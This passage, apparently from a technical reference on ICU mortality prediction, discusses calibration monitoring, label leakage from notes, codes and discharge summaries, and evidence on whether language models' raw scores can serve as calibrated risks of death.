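Model A misses half of the deaths in the healthier group and 29% in the sicker one, although every risk it gives is correct. Equalizing recall would require a different threshold for each group, so some patients with the same risk would get different care. For a score that triggers a review, correct risks in each group seem a better goal than equal recall, because the threshold then represents the same risk in both groups.

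In the eICU study, Singh and colleagues also found that the share of deaths a model missed differed between the two groups by a median of 9 percentage points. Different death rates could explain part of that gap, and that part would remain even with perfect calibration. The differences in slope are better evidence of a fault in the model.

### How often to check again

No single interval for rechecking calibration suits every hospital, because the number of deaths limits how quickly a problem can be detected. Suppose a unit with 1,000 admissions and 100 deaths a year uses a model that ranks patients as well as model A does, and drift makes it predict a quarter too many deaths. After three months, it has predicted about 31 deaths and 25 patients have died. Chance can move the number of deaths by about four in either direction, so the gap of six is weak evidence of drift. After six months,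 the gap is about 12 and chance accounts for 5 or 6, which is enough to justify a correction. A group of ten such units could detect the same problem within a few weeks if it affected them all.

A single unit's data therefore support little more than a yearly intercept update and a check at six months. Errors in the slope or in one patient group take longer to find. While a unit waits for enough deaths to detect an error, patients receive wrong risk estimates, so it makes sense to monitor the inputs as well. Researchers did this for a mortality warning system on the general wards of seven Toronto hospitals, updating models when a shift in the data looked harmful.

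A hospital using a model that reads notes should monitor measures such as average note length, the share of words the model does not recognize, and average predicted risk. A change in any of these can reveal a new template within days, before patient outcomes are known. When the hospital adopts a new records system, note template or drafting software, it should also stop displaying the probabilities until someone has rechecked them.

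## Do the notes foresee death or record it?

Adding notes to a model usually improves its ranking of ICU patients by risk of death. The gain depends on the model's other inputs and on when staff wrote the notes. Some of the best published results come from notes written after the patient's outcome was already determined.

### What notes add

*Validation of Prediction Models for Critical Care Outcomes Using Natural Language Processing* (2018) reports the largest test, on 101,196 patients from 20 ICUs at three hospitals. Of these patients, 10.4% died in hospital. Marafino, Park and colleagues fitted three logistic regressions to data from the first 24 hours in the ICU. The first used only the highest and lowest value of each vital sign and laboratory test. The second added trends and variability from all the measurements, and the third also used the 1,000 most frequent words in each hospital's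 notes.

AUROC rose from 0.831 to 0.899 with all the measurements and to 0.922 with the notes added. AUPRC rose from 0.265 to 0.434 and then to 0.545, against a chance level of about 0.10. The notes supplied about a quarter of the total gain in AUROC and two fifths of the gain in AUPRC. They also helped when a model moved to another hospital, raising AUROC by 0.021 to 0.077 in all six pairings of a training hospital with a test hospital.

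The evidence on calibration is more limited. Marafino and colleagues applied a modified Hosmer–Lemeshow test to the pooled data, and all three models passed. However, a pooled test does not show whether the models were calibrated at each hospital.

The paper also reports that 92.3% of patients in the "top decile of predicted mortality" died, which cannot refer to the top tenth of patients. That group would have about 10,120 people and include about 9,340 of the 10,505 deaths. Even if every survivor in the group ranked above every patient who died, AUPRC would be at least 0.70, but the reported value is 0.545. The 92.3% figure makes sense if it describes patients with a predicted risk above 90%, presumably a much smaller group. In that case, it is mildly reassuring about calibration for the highest predicted risks.

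Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2018) studied 25,947 MIMIC-III admissions in *Inclusion of Unstructured Clinical Text Improves Early Prediction of Death or Prolonged ICU Stay*. They predicted death in hospital or an ICU stay of at least seven days, which occurred in 21.2% of patients. Adding 500 phrases from the first 48 hours of notes raised the AUROC of their best model from 0.83 to 0.89. They judged calibration by looking at the plots and called it at least fair.

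Bakumenko and colleagues combined a notes model with a vital-signs model. The ensemble had an AUPRC of 0.565, compared with 0.526 for notes alone and 0.485 for vital signs alone. The two models disagreed about whether risk was high in 16.1% of test stays, and 27.9% of those patients died. In 360 of the 394 disagreements, the notes model gave the higher risk, probably in part because its raw risks were inflated.

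Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026), in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day*, used MIMIC-IV data from the first six hours in the ICU to predict death in hospital within 30 days. Only 19.6% of stays had a radiology report in that time. Adding the reports produced no measurable gain in AUPRC, which changed by 0.0004 (confidence interval −0.0036 to 0.0044). Among the 1,904 test patients who had a report, AUROC rose by only 0.0009.

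The team then repeated the experiment with nursing and physician notes from MIMIC-III and again found no reliable gain. The test set had only 263 deaths, so the experiment could have missed an AUPRC gain of about 0.01. The text model was also weak, since it used a frozen transformer and read only the first 256 tokens.

| Study | Notes from | Structured inputs | AUROC without notes | AUROC with notes |
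|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weissman and colleagues | First 48 hours in hospital | 18 variables | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Bakumenko and colleagues | First 48 hours in the ICU | 17 variables, hourly | 0.855 | 0.891 |
| Marafino and colleagues | First 24 hours in the ICU | 192 summary measures | 0.899 | 0.922 |
| Ismukhamedova and colleagues | First 6 hours in the ICU | 1,587 summary measures | 0.897 | 0.897 |

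The gain from adding notes shrinks as the structured data get richer and the time window gets shorter. Both explanations are plausible, since the word "intubated" adds little to a model that already has ventilator data, and staff have not written much six hours after admission. The studies differ in too many other ways to separate the two.

### Findings, opinions and outcomes

Some words record findings that the structured data lack. In Marafino and colleagues' model, the terms that raised predicted risk most were "pupils" (as in fixed pupils) and "gag" (the gag reflex), both signs of brain function that doctors check by hand. "Extubated" lowered it most. Other strong terms, such as "meropenem", an antibiotic, name treatments that hospitals also record in structured form, so they added information only because this model did not use those records.

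Other words record the clinician's own prognosis. In Weissman and colleagues' logistic regression, the strongest predictor was "poor prognosis", which was associated with roughly triple the odds of death or a long stay. *Sentiment in nursing notes as an indicator of out-of-hospital mortality* (Waudby-Smith, Tran and colleagues, 2018) used a general-purpose word list to score the tone of nursing notes for 27,477 patients. Adding tone to SAPS II, sex and type of ICU raised AUROC for death within 30 days from 0.809 to 0.819.

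Structured data can carry a similar signal. Ismukhamedova and colleagues fitted a model to how often staff had recorded each measurement, without the values. Its AUROC was 0.790, close to the 0.793 of SAPS II, presumably because staff check patients more often when they are worried. CONCERN uses the same pattern.

A prognosis in a note is real foresight, but the clinician made the prediction. A score that repeats it may help a rapid-response team that has never met the patient, but it offers little to the doctor who wrote the note. Displaying the score could also create a feedback loop, because a doctor who sees a high risk may write "poor prognosis", which raises the next score. Marafino and colleagues add that staff could deliberately inflate predicted risk through their notes.

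The last kind of text, such as "expired" or "comfort measures only", records an outcome that is already settled. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give the example of a nursing note about a patient whose family had asked for comfort measures only. Staff had started morphine and stopped the drugs that supported the patient's blood pressure. A model that gives this patient a high risk of death is right, but it is detecting an outcome that was settled before the note was written, not predicting it.

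It can be hard to tell whether a note predicts death or records a decision that leads to it. "Poor prognosis" on the first morning is a judgement, while the same words an hour before staff withdraw life support are close to a record of that decision. To address this, Weissman and colleagues excluded patients who had a documented limit on life support in the first 48 hours. Their earlier models included those patients and discriminated better, which suggests that part of the earlier performance came from decisions staff had already made.

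### Reading the discharge summary

Label leakage occurs when a model's input reveals the outcome and would not exist at the time of the prediction. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) seems to contain a clear case. The 2025 version of this benchmark compares language models with trained models on several tasks, including predicting death in hospital. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, reached an AUROC of 0.976 without any training examples, while the best fine-tuned model reached 0.915. Zhu and colleagues concluded that recent language models decisively outperform fine-tuned ones on clinical notes.

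The model was prompted to estimate the likelihood that the patient would die during the current hospital stay, but the notes were discharge summaries, which often state the outcome. The paper's listed cleaning steps remove placeholders, punctuation and capital letters, but not statements about death. The prompt's sample answer gives a 90% risk to a patient leaving the ICU for a palliative care ward.

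The paper's other results fit this reading. DeepSeek-R1's AUROC fell to 0.582 when it predicted readmission or death within 30 days after discharge, events that happen too late to appear in a summary. The AUROC of another language model, o3-mini-high, fell less, from about 0.975 to 0.876. DeepSeek-R1 reached at most 0.840 for death in hospital when it was given structured records instead of summaries, even though those records ran to the end of the stay.

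The test set also had only 200 patients, 17 of whom died. DeepSeek-R1's lead disappeared on AUPRC, where it scored 0.696 and the best fine-tuned model scored 0.714, with standard deviations around 0.10. The fine-tuned models read only the first 512 tokens of each summary, compared with up to 8,192 for the language models, so they may have missed the description of how the stay ended. Zhu and colleagues reported only AUROC and AUPRC for this task, and 17 deaths would have been far too few for a calibration curve.

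The benchmark shows that language models can extract an outcome from a long document, which is useful for building datasets, but it is not evidence that they can predict death from first-day notes.

### Diagnosis codes and length of stay

Leakage is common in structured data too. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage of Same-Admission Clinical* (December 2025), Ramadan, Liu and colleagues predicted death in hospital for 180,640 MIMIC-IV patients from billing diagnoses alone. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976. The most influential codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care.

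Trained coders assign these diagnoses after discharge, as the MIMIC documentation warns. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 92 well-cited studies that used MIMIC to predict an outcome of the same admission, and found that 37 used the codes as inputs. The networks of Yan and colleagues, which ranked patients much less well outside Boston, also relied on such codes.

A check for obvious words like "death" would miss some leaked codes. A superficial injury to the cornea was among the 20 most important codes in one of the models. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable, so the code is associated with survival.

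Length of stay leaks the outcome in a similar way. When Ismukhamedova and colleagues gave their model each patient's total length of stay, its AUROC for death within 48 hours in a Stanford database was 0.942, compared with 0.784 without that input. A patient who dies within two days necessarily has a short stay, and nobody knows the total length of a stay until it ends.

### Why both measures can look good

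Leakage can improve discrimination and leave calibration perfect in a retrospective test, because the leaked text is in the test records as well as the training records. Of the 1,000 patients in the earlier examples, 100 die. Suppose the phrase "comfort measures only" appears in the complete records of 50 of those who die and of no survivors, and that staff always write it after the time of prediction. Of these 50 patients, 40 come from the highest risk band, 8 from the middle one and 2 from the lowest.

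A model trained on the complete records gives these 50 patients a risk of 100%. For patients without the phrase, it learns the death rate in each band, which is 33% in the highest (20 of 60), 9.4% in the middle (18 of 192) and 1.7% in the lowest (12 of 698). When staff use the model, the phrase is not yet in the notes, so all 100 patients in the highest band get a risk of 33%, and 60 of them die.

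| Measure | Model A, no leakage | Leaky model, complete records | Leaky model, live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.863 | 0.896 | 0.863 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Brier score | 0.060 | 0.041 | 0.068 |
| Predicted deaths (actual: 100) | 100 | 100 | 64 |
| Patients above a 40% threshold | 100 | 50 | 0 |

A team comparing the models on past records would choose the leaky one on every measure. In live use, it would miss a third of the expected deaths, and an alert set at 40% would never go off. This is because the model has learned that patients without the phrase are fairly safe, and no patient has the phrase at the time of prediction.

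This is a problem for the view that a team should get the ranking right first and correct the probabilities later. The AUROC used to choose the model was inflated, and recalibrating on the same past records would change nothing. Recalibrating on live patients would fix most of the error in this example, because the three bands stay in the right order. A real model may do worse. Marafino and colleagues warn that terms such as "expired" can crowd out other predictors, and if a model never learned to use the fixed pupils, recalibration cannot add that information.

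External validation may not expose the leak either. Clinicians at other hospitals also write "comfort measures only", so a leaky model can transfer well from one set of complete records to another.

### What happens when the cues are removed

Cho, Bow and colleagues (2026), in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, measured the effect of removing leaked cues when predicting discharge rather than death. Their fine-tuned transformer predicted whether patients would go home the day after elective spine surgery. It relied heavily on words about discharge, even though the team had filtered the notes by date. The team masked the discharge-related words that had an unusually large influence on the predictions and retrained the model.

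Retraining the model without the cues lowered its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.85 and improved its Brier score from 0.09 to 0.07. The retrained model made fewer highly confident predictions, which is probably why its probabilities were better. The cues had improved the ranking but made the model overconfident. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures, so the evidence is modest.

The paper also reports a much larger improvement in Brier score, from 0.09 to 0.02, for a model that combined notes with structured data. That comparison is not usable, because a rarer outcome lowers the Brier score by itself. About 22% of patients went home the next day in the first set of results, but the precision and recall in the second imply that about 4% did.

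The study may still contain a leak that masking words cannot remove. Cho and colleagues used only notes from the day of surgery for patients who went home the next day, but notes up to two days before discharge for the others. A note from the third day after surgery shows that the patient did not go home on the first. Waudby-Smith and colleagues had a milder form of this problem because they averaged all notes from the admission, including those written long after the first day, except notes from the 12 hours before a death.

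### How to test for leakage

The prediction time has to be the same for every patient, whatever happened to them later. Ramadan and colleagues advise researchers to fix it in advance and to use only data the record system had stored by then. They also recommend a short statement in each paper on when each type of input becomes available.

Filing time matters because the time on a document can be misleading. In MIMIC-IV, 1,211 ICU stays had a discharge summary dated within the first six hours, but staff filed 98.6% of those summaries later. The death rate in these stays was 34.9%, compared with 12.0% overall. Filtering by document date would have included these summaries. Ismukhamedova and colleagues filtered by filing time, which also removed 11.0% of the bedside measurements from the window. MIMIC-III has no filing times for radiology reports or laboratory results, so researchers cannot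 fully apply this check there.

Researchers should also leave out patients who had already died at the prediction time and, if the model will be used for alerts, those already on comfort care. Marafino and colleagues repeated their analysis on patients who were alive at 24 hours, and the gains from notes were similar. That is good evidence against the crudest leakage, but this restriction doesn't remove patients on comfort care.

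Retraining the model without the excluded patients is safer than rescoring the old one, because only retraining changes what a model has learned from patients who died during the window. For deaths within 48 hours, Ismukhamedova and colleagues first found that radiology text raised AUPRC by 0.0088. When they rescored the same models on patients who had survived six hours, the gain was 0.0111. When they retrained the models on those survivors, the text lowered AUPRC by 0.0058. All three estimates are imprecise.

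Reading a model's most influential terms takes little effort and catches the obvious leaks. Marafino and colleagues checked their word lists and found neither "expired" nor "CMO", the abbreviation for comfort measures only. Their lists held only the 1,000 most frequent words at each hospital, so this check is harder for a transformer, which can use any phrase. A team can then mask the suspicious phrases, retrain the model and compare its performance. A large fall in AUROC means that the model depended on those phrases, but a clinician has to decide whether they were leaks or legitimate opinions.

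Results by time to death are another clue. Ismukhamedova and colleagues' full model had an AUROC of 0.952 for deaths within 48 hours and 0.838 for deaths after day 30. Some decline is normal, since imminent deaths are easier to predict. A model that does well only on deaths in the first few hours after the prediction is probably relying on notes about decisions that staff have already made.

The most convincing test is to run the model on live notes without showing anyone its predictions. If a unit with 1,000 admissions a year ran the leaky model from the example, after three months it would see about 16 predicted deaths and 25 actual ones, a gap about twice as large as chance would usually produce. The first warning would come sooner, because the model would give nobody a risk above 33% on live notes, after giving 5% of patients a risk of 100% on the complete records.

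## Can a language model's number be read as a risk of death?

In most tests so far, a language model's number could not be read as a risk of death unless someone first corrected it against local outcomes. A model working from a prompt alone has not learned the local death rate, so its scores may rank patients sensibly even when they are several times too high. The evidence comes from both older and newer models, and little of it concerns ICU notes.

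### Ways to get a score

The two simplest scores are the percentage the model writes and the probability it assigns to its answer, known as the answer-token score.

The answer-token score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to every possible next token. After a yes-or-no question about death, the score is

score = P(death answer) / [P(death answer) + P(survival answer)].

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" a probability of 0.45, with other words sharing the rest, the score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.45) = 0.40. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, a team can ask the same question many times and use the share of answers that predict death, though ten repeats allow only 11 different scores.

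A classifier can also use the model's internal state, the list of numbers h that the last layer computes from the text. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, explain how this relates to the answer-token score:

answer-token log-odds ≈ u · h,

classifier log-odds = a · h + b.

The model's general training fixes the weights u, whereas a team estimates a and b from patients with known outcomes. The constant b lets the average prediction match the local death rate, and the answer-token score has no such fitted constant. In one test on cancer patients, a classifier trained on 8,126 records raised AUROC by only 0.011 over the answer-token score, so the weights u ranked patients nearly as well as fitted weights did. The classifier's own probabilities would still need correcting, because its training weighted deaths more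 heavily.

Finally, a team can fine-tune the language model on patients with known outcomes, which takes the most data and computing.

### What the raw numbers look like

*TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' stated percentages for death in hospital with their answer-token probabilities on 3,228 MIMIC-III test stays. Two open-weight models from 2025, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-14B, read ICU measurements written out as text, without notes. In this comparison, they answered without reasoning first.

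| Model and score | Share of patients at the most common value | Share at the seven most common values | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, stated percentage | 37.0% | 75.3% | 55 |
| gpt-oss-120b, answer token | 2.3% | 10.5% | 1,375 |
| Qwen3-14B, stated percentage | 32.9% | 86.5% | 37 |
| Qwen3-14B, answer token | 2.3% | 14.0% | 137 |

The model gave about a third of patients the same percentage. Recalibration could replace that percentage with the group's actual death rate, but every patient in the group would still have the same predicted risk.

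Answer-token probabilities are finer-grained, but they became useless as estimates of risk once the models reasoned before answering. gpt-oss-120b gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 0.9998 for every patient. In 71.7% of its rationales, the text just before the answer already stated the verdict. The answer-token probability then measures how predictable the next word is after "this patient is likely to die", rather than how likely the patient is to die.

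The share of repeated answers that predict death is also a poor estimate of risk. With ten answers per patient, gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.760 and a Brier score of 0.211, and Qwen3-14B had 0.693 and 0.519. Assigning every patient the benchmark's death rate would give a Brier score of about 0.10 (lower is better). Telling the models to weigh the evidence for both outcomes lowered their Brier scores only to 0.185 and 0.507. Jang and colleagues needed about 30 answers per patient before this method ranked patients better, by AUPRC, than a single stated percentage.

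In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) asked whether such numbers can serve as pre-test probabilities, a doctor's estimates of how likely a patient is to have a disease before the test results arrive. They gave Mistral-7B (2023) and Llama3-70B (2024) the measurements of 660 hospital patients as text; 43% of the patients had sepsis, 16% an arrhythmia and 11% heart failure. The answer-token scores always fell between 0.323 and 0.337, and their average AUROC was 0.499, about the same as chance.

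Their ECE for sepsis was nonetheless 0.07, better than the 0.09 of a classifier trained on the same patients' data, because a near-constant score of 33% happens to be fairly close to the 43% death rate. For heart failure, which had a death rate of 11%, the ECE was 0.21 to 0.25.

The percentages the models stated were no better, with an average AUROC of 0.509, and they were unstable. Llama3's percentages for heart failure had an ECE of 0.77, which is possible only if the average stated risk was above 65%. The ECE fell to 0.01 when the prompt also gave the patient's sex. A classifier trained on the models' internal states did much better, and for sepsis it came close to the classifier trained on the raw data.

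*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) used US census data and found that answer-token scores carried a strong signal but were badly calibrated. Models were underconfident before being trained to follow instructions and overconfident afterwards. Asking models to state a number improved calibration considerably, whereas Gao and colleagues found the reverse in most of their comparisons.

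*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested two 2024 models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that their calibration curves often lay entirely above or entirely below the diagonal. This kind of miscalibration is the easiest to correct, because an intercept update may be enough. The direction of the error varied, however, so a hospital would still need its own outcome data to determine whether the predicted risks were too high or too low.

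### Changing the prompt without improving the ranking

Zhan and colleagues' experiment separates ranking from calibration better than any other test of language models on clinical notes. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from 2025, the discharge summaries of Boston patients with 11 types of cancer who had left hospital alive, and had it predict death within 90 days of discharge. The test set had 5,666 records, of which 912 (16.1%) ended in death. The summary is available at discharge, so using it is legitimate, but it can make the task easier. For example, 149 of the 176 patients sent to hospice died, and leaving out all 176 lowered AUROC from 0.858 to 0.840.

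The team first used an earlier study's prompt, which asked for POSITIVE or NEGATIVE without explaining that NEGATIVE meant death. They then reworded the prompt to explain this. Two further versions put the summaries and outcomes of five earlier patients before the new patient's summary. The five were either the most similar patients in the database or chosen at random. The score was the probability of the answer token, and a score of 50% or more counted as a prediction of death.

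| Prompt | AUROC | Predicted to die | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.828 | 69% | 46.9% | – |
| Reworded | 0.858 | 36% | 75.1% | 0.227 |
| Reworded, five random examples | 0.809 | 18% | 82.7% | 0.145 |
| Reworded, five similar examples | 0.818 | 18% | 82.8% | 0.144 |
| Reworded, cut-off fitted to each cancer | 0.858 | 9% | 86.5% | 0.227 |

Both similar and random examples made the model's ranking of patients worse. Accuracy and the Brier score still improved, so a team looking only at those measures would wrongly conclude that examples help the model judge risk. Examples mainly made the model predict death less often, which brought the share of predicted deaths close to the real 16%. Since most patients survive, fewer predictions of death meant fewer false alarms and higher accuracy. The Brier score improved because reliability improved by more than resolution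 fell.

Zhan and colleagues chose one cut-off per cancer on separate patients and applied it to the reworded prompt's scores. The scores did not change, so AUROC and the Brier score stayed the same, but accuracy rose above that of both prompts with examples in all 11 cancers. This confirms that the reworded prompt had already ranked patients better and that only the cut-off had been wrong.

The fitted cut-offs were 0.998 or higher. Accuracy is highest when the cut-off is at the score where about half of patients die, so a score of 0.998 corresponded to roughly an even chance of death. A doctor who read that score as a probability would have greatly overestimated the risk. The prompts with examples did not give usable risks either, because their Brier score of 0.144 is worse than the score of about 0.13 from giving every patient the average death rate for their cancer.

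Accuracy is also the wrong target for choosing a cut-off. Predicting survival for everyone was 83.6% accurate, which was more accurate than either prompt with examples. Based on the averages in the table, the fitted cut-off identified only about a third of the patients who died, compared with about four fifths for the 50% cut-off.

The examples probably lowered AUROC because the model's answer followed the number of deaths among them. With random examples, showing more patients who had died raised the new patient's score, although the examples were unrelated to that patient. With similar examples, the number of deaths is informative, but by itself it ranks patients with an AUROC of only about 0.72. When the model gave weight to this number, it relied less on the patient's own summary, which is a better signal. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reached an AUROC of 0.871 without examples and also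 did worse with them.

Zhan and colleagues tried to correct the predictions without using outcomes, by predicting death for patients whose score was above the average for their cancer. This rule still predicted death for 36% of patients. If a hospital knows the outcomes of some patients, it seems better to keep the prompt that ranks patients best and use those outcomes to recalibrate its scores than to include the outcomes in the prompt.

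### When a lower Brier score belongs to the worse model

Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's models from 2022 and 2023. One task was to predict from structured triage data whether an emergency patient would move to the ICU within 24 hours. GPT-3.5 had an AUROC of 0.517 and a Brier score of 0.06, while GPT-4 had an AUROC of 0.602 and a Brier score of 0.219. GPT-3.5 could barely distinguish patients who would move to the ICU from those who would not. It would still appear much better calibrated than GPT-4, because Brown and colleagues treat the Brier score, for which lower is better, as a measure of calibration.

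An invented example with similar numbers shows how this happens. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients move to the ICU. Model E gives everyone a risk of 0%. Model F gives a risk of 60% to 310 patients, 30 of whom move, and a risk of 40% to the other 690, 30 of whom also move.

| Model | Predictions | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0% for everyone | 0.50 | 0.060 |
| F | 60% or 40% | 0.60 | 0.222 |
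| F, recalibrated | 9.7% or 4.3% | 0.60 | 0.056 |

Model E's low Brier score is just the event rate. Model F's predictions contain some information about who will move, but its risks are far too high, so the 940 patients who do not move add a large penalty to its Brier score. Recalibration removes most of that penalty, but F still scores barely better than the 0.0564 from giving everyone a 6% risk, because an AUROC of 0.60 is weak.

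The scaled Brier score would expose model E at once, because its value for E is slightly below 0.

Adding labelled examples to the prompts again affected AUROC and Brier score differently. With five examples, GPT-3.5's AUROC for predicting ICU transfer rose from 0.517 to 0.608, but its Brier score worsened from 0.06 to 0.078. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.219 to 0.152, while its AUROC hardly changed, at 0.610. On a second task, predicting discharge within 24 hours, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on both measures. Decision trees trained on each hospital's own data did much better than both models on both tasks, with an AUROC of 0.894 and a Brier score of 0.042 for ICU transfer.

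GPT-4 has done better with more informative inputs. The review *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine* describes a study in which GPT-4 predicted death in hospital after cardiac arrest with an AUROC of 0.85, about as well as established scores. The prompt contained 16 factors taken from those scores, so researchers had already selected the relevant information.

### First-day ICU notes

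Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, tested the prediction task closest to the one this reference describes. They gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, all the notes from the first 24 hours in the ICU for MIMIC-III patients with acute kidney failure, and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" on whether each patient was at high risk of dying in hospital.

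GPT-4o answered "yes" for 93% of the patients who died and 87% of those who survived. The test sample was balanced, but 19.3% of patients in the full group died. At that rate, the model would flag about 88% of patients, and about 20% of those flagged would die. A flag would therefore barely change a patient's estimated risk of death.

Part of the problem may be that the question asks whether the patient is at "high risk". An ICU patient with kidney failure is at high risk by ordinary standards, so "yes" is a reasonable answer even if the patient will probably survive. The probability of "yes" then depends on what "high risk" means as well as on how ill the patient is.

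The model's answers also depended on how much staff had written. Among patients who died, notes averaged 461 tokens for those the model missed and 1,376 for those it identified. Among survivors, notes averaged 1,812 tokens for those it wrongly flagged and 922 for the others. The wrongly flagged survivors' notes often listed severe conditions and contained radiology phrases such as "cannot be excluded". A hospital whose radiologists hedge more, or whose staff copy earlier text into new notes, could therefore see higher scores for patients who are no sicker.

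The team tried to correct the scores with conformal prediction, which replaces a probability with a set of possible answers, built to include the right one in a chosen share of cases, here 90%. The sets included the right answer in 90.4% of cases overall, but for 99.7% of patients who died and only 81.1% of survivors. At the real death rate, overall coverage would be about 85%, below the target. Two thirds of the sets contained both "yes" and "no", so they gave a doctor no information about whether the patient would die.

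### Fine-tuning on outcomes

Jang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, a very small language model from 2025, to give better risk estimates. The model writes one rationale for survival and one for death, then immediately gives its answer. The rationales don't state a verdict, so the probability of the answer token does not collapse to 0 or 1.

In the first stage of training, the model learned from a stronger model's rationales, paired with the real outcomes. In the second, it wrote its own rationales. A reward favored rationales that led to higher scores for patients who died than for survivors, and a separate loss trained the answer-token probability directly on each patient's outcome.

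| Qwen3-4B on MIMIC-III measurements | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, stated percentage | 0.693 | 0.609 | 0.484 |
| After the first stage | 0.864 | 0.214 | 0.153 |
| After the second stage | 0.867 | 0.032 | 0.077 |

The first stage produced nearly all the improvement in ranking, but its probabilities were worse than assigning every patient the average risk. Oversampling of deaths in the training data is a likely cause. The second stage barely changed the ranking but corrected most of the miscalibration.

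The final model ranked MIMIC-III patients slightly better than the best specialized network in the comparison, which had an AUROC of 0.855. Its mean expected calibration error (ECE) across five datasets was 0.038, but each test used held-out patients from the same dataset as the training data. These results show that a language model can produce well-calibrated risks after training on local outcomes.

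### Newer models

Most published tests use models that are at least one generation old, partly because the terms for using MIMIC and eICU data prohibit sending records to outside language-model services. Jang and colleagues therefore tested GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, only on two other datasets.

The first task was to predict in-hospital death among ICU patients from a 2012 research competition, about 14% of whom died. GPT-5.1 stated percentages with an AUROC of 0.839, an ECE of 0.085 and a Brier score of 0.103. A constant prediction would have a Brier score of about 0.12, so this is a rare case of an untuned language model whose raw ICU risks beat the base rate. The second task was to predict sepsis within six hours, which 4% of patients developed. GPT-5.1's AUROC there was 0.722 and its Brier score was 0.084, more than twice the 0.039 of a constant prediction. The same model can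 therefore be usable for one outcome and misleading for another, and a clinician could not tell which from its answers.

*Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* reports similar discrimination. GPT-based models given clinical data and brain scans separated patients with good and poor outcomes about as well as an established bedside score.

Zhu and colleagues reported a very high AUROC for DeepSeek-R1, but they used discharge summaries, which often state the outcome, so the result provides little evidence of how well newer models predict death in advance.

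The most recent model tested in detail is GPT-5.6-Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) gave it short descriptions of patients with one of five types of cancer and asked for the probability that each patient would be alive at each half-year from 0 to 10 years. They compared its answers with the predictions of a random survival forest, an ensemble of decision trees trained on patients from the same cohort.

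GPT-5.6-Sol's estimates of how long patients would live were often nearly as accurate as the forest's. For lung cancer in one cohort, its average error was 2.35 years, compared with 2.16 for the forest. For prostate cancer, its average error was smaller than the forest's, at 5.52 years compared with 6.58. But it was worse than the forest at ranking patients by survival time for every cancer in both cohorts. For the same prostate patients, it ordered about 75% of comparable pairs correctly, and the forest ordered 82%.

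Zhan and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which the scores ranked patients well but were on the wrong scale. A model that knows the typical survival for a type of cancer can make estimates that are reasonable on average without distinguishing much between patients who have it.

Calibration remained poor. According to the results section, GPT-5.6-Sol failed the calibration test for every cancer type in both cohorts, but the discussion section lists colorectal and prostate cancer as exceptions in one cohort. Either way, most of its survival curves were wrong, and they were usually too pessimistic at longer horizons. Rerunning the prompts changed a patient's predicted survival by only about 0.23 years on average, so the errors were largely systematic, the kind that recalibration can address.

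Language models' risk estimates have improved because the models have become more capable overall, but nobody appears to have tested a 2026 model's stated risks of in-hospital death on ICU notes with a full calibration curve.

### Risk in words

Many people will ask a language model for an explanation and get a word such as "likely" instead of a percentage. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) asked four chatbots in March 2025 what percentage such words mean. The table compares the chatbots' average answers with those of people in earlier studies and with the European Commission's definitions for drug side effects.

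| Word | European Commission | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Grok 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10% | 5% | 6% | 2% | 4% |
| Possible | – | 43% | 25% | 56% | 14% | 26% |
| Common | 1–10% | 59% | 39% | 66% | 25% | 17% |
| Likely | – | 72% | 68% | 74% | 67% | 68% |

The chatbots and people gave similar probabilities for "likely", but the chatbots' probabilities for "possible" ranged from 14% to 56%. If a family asked what a doctor meant by saying that death is "possible", one chatbot could give them a risk four times as high as another.

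The percentage also changed significantly in 33 of 40 combinations of chatbot and word when the question sounded anxious or was about a more severe condition. Unless the researchers required a number, GPT-4o declined to give one 93.5% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 30.9% of the time. Refusals were more common when the question sounded anxious, and relatives of an ICU patient are likely to sound anxious.

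In a later paper, *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested the opposite direction, from numbers to words. They gave nine models sets of simulated predictions and had them choose from seven phrases between "exceptionally unlikely" and "virtually certain". GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, chose the same phrase for the same numbers every time, and its phrases were on average within 8 percentage points of the values experts attach to them. Most of the others were smaller open models, which often put the phrases in the wrong order.

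All nine were poor at describing how uncertain the prediction was. They mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", even when the simulated predictions were very tightly grouped. Including the summary figures in the prompt did not help, which suggests that they struggled with choosing the words and not with the arithmetic.

A hospital could reasonably use a recent language model to put into words a risk that a separately calibrated model has calculated. It should show the percentage next to the words, because families and clinicians attach different numbers to the same word.
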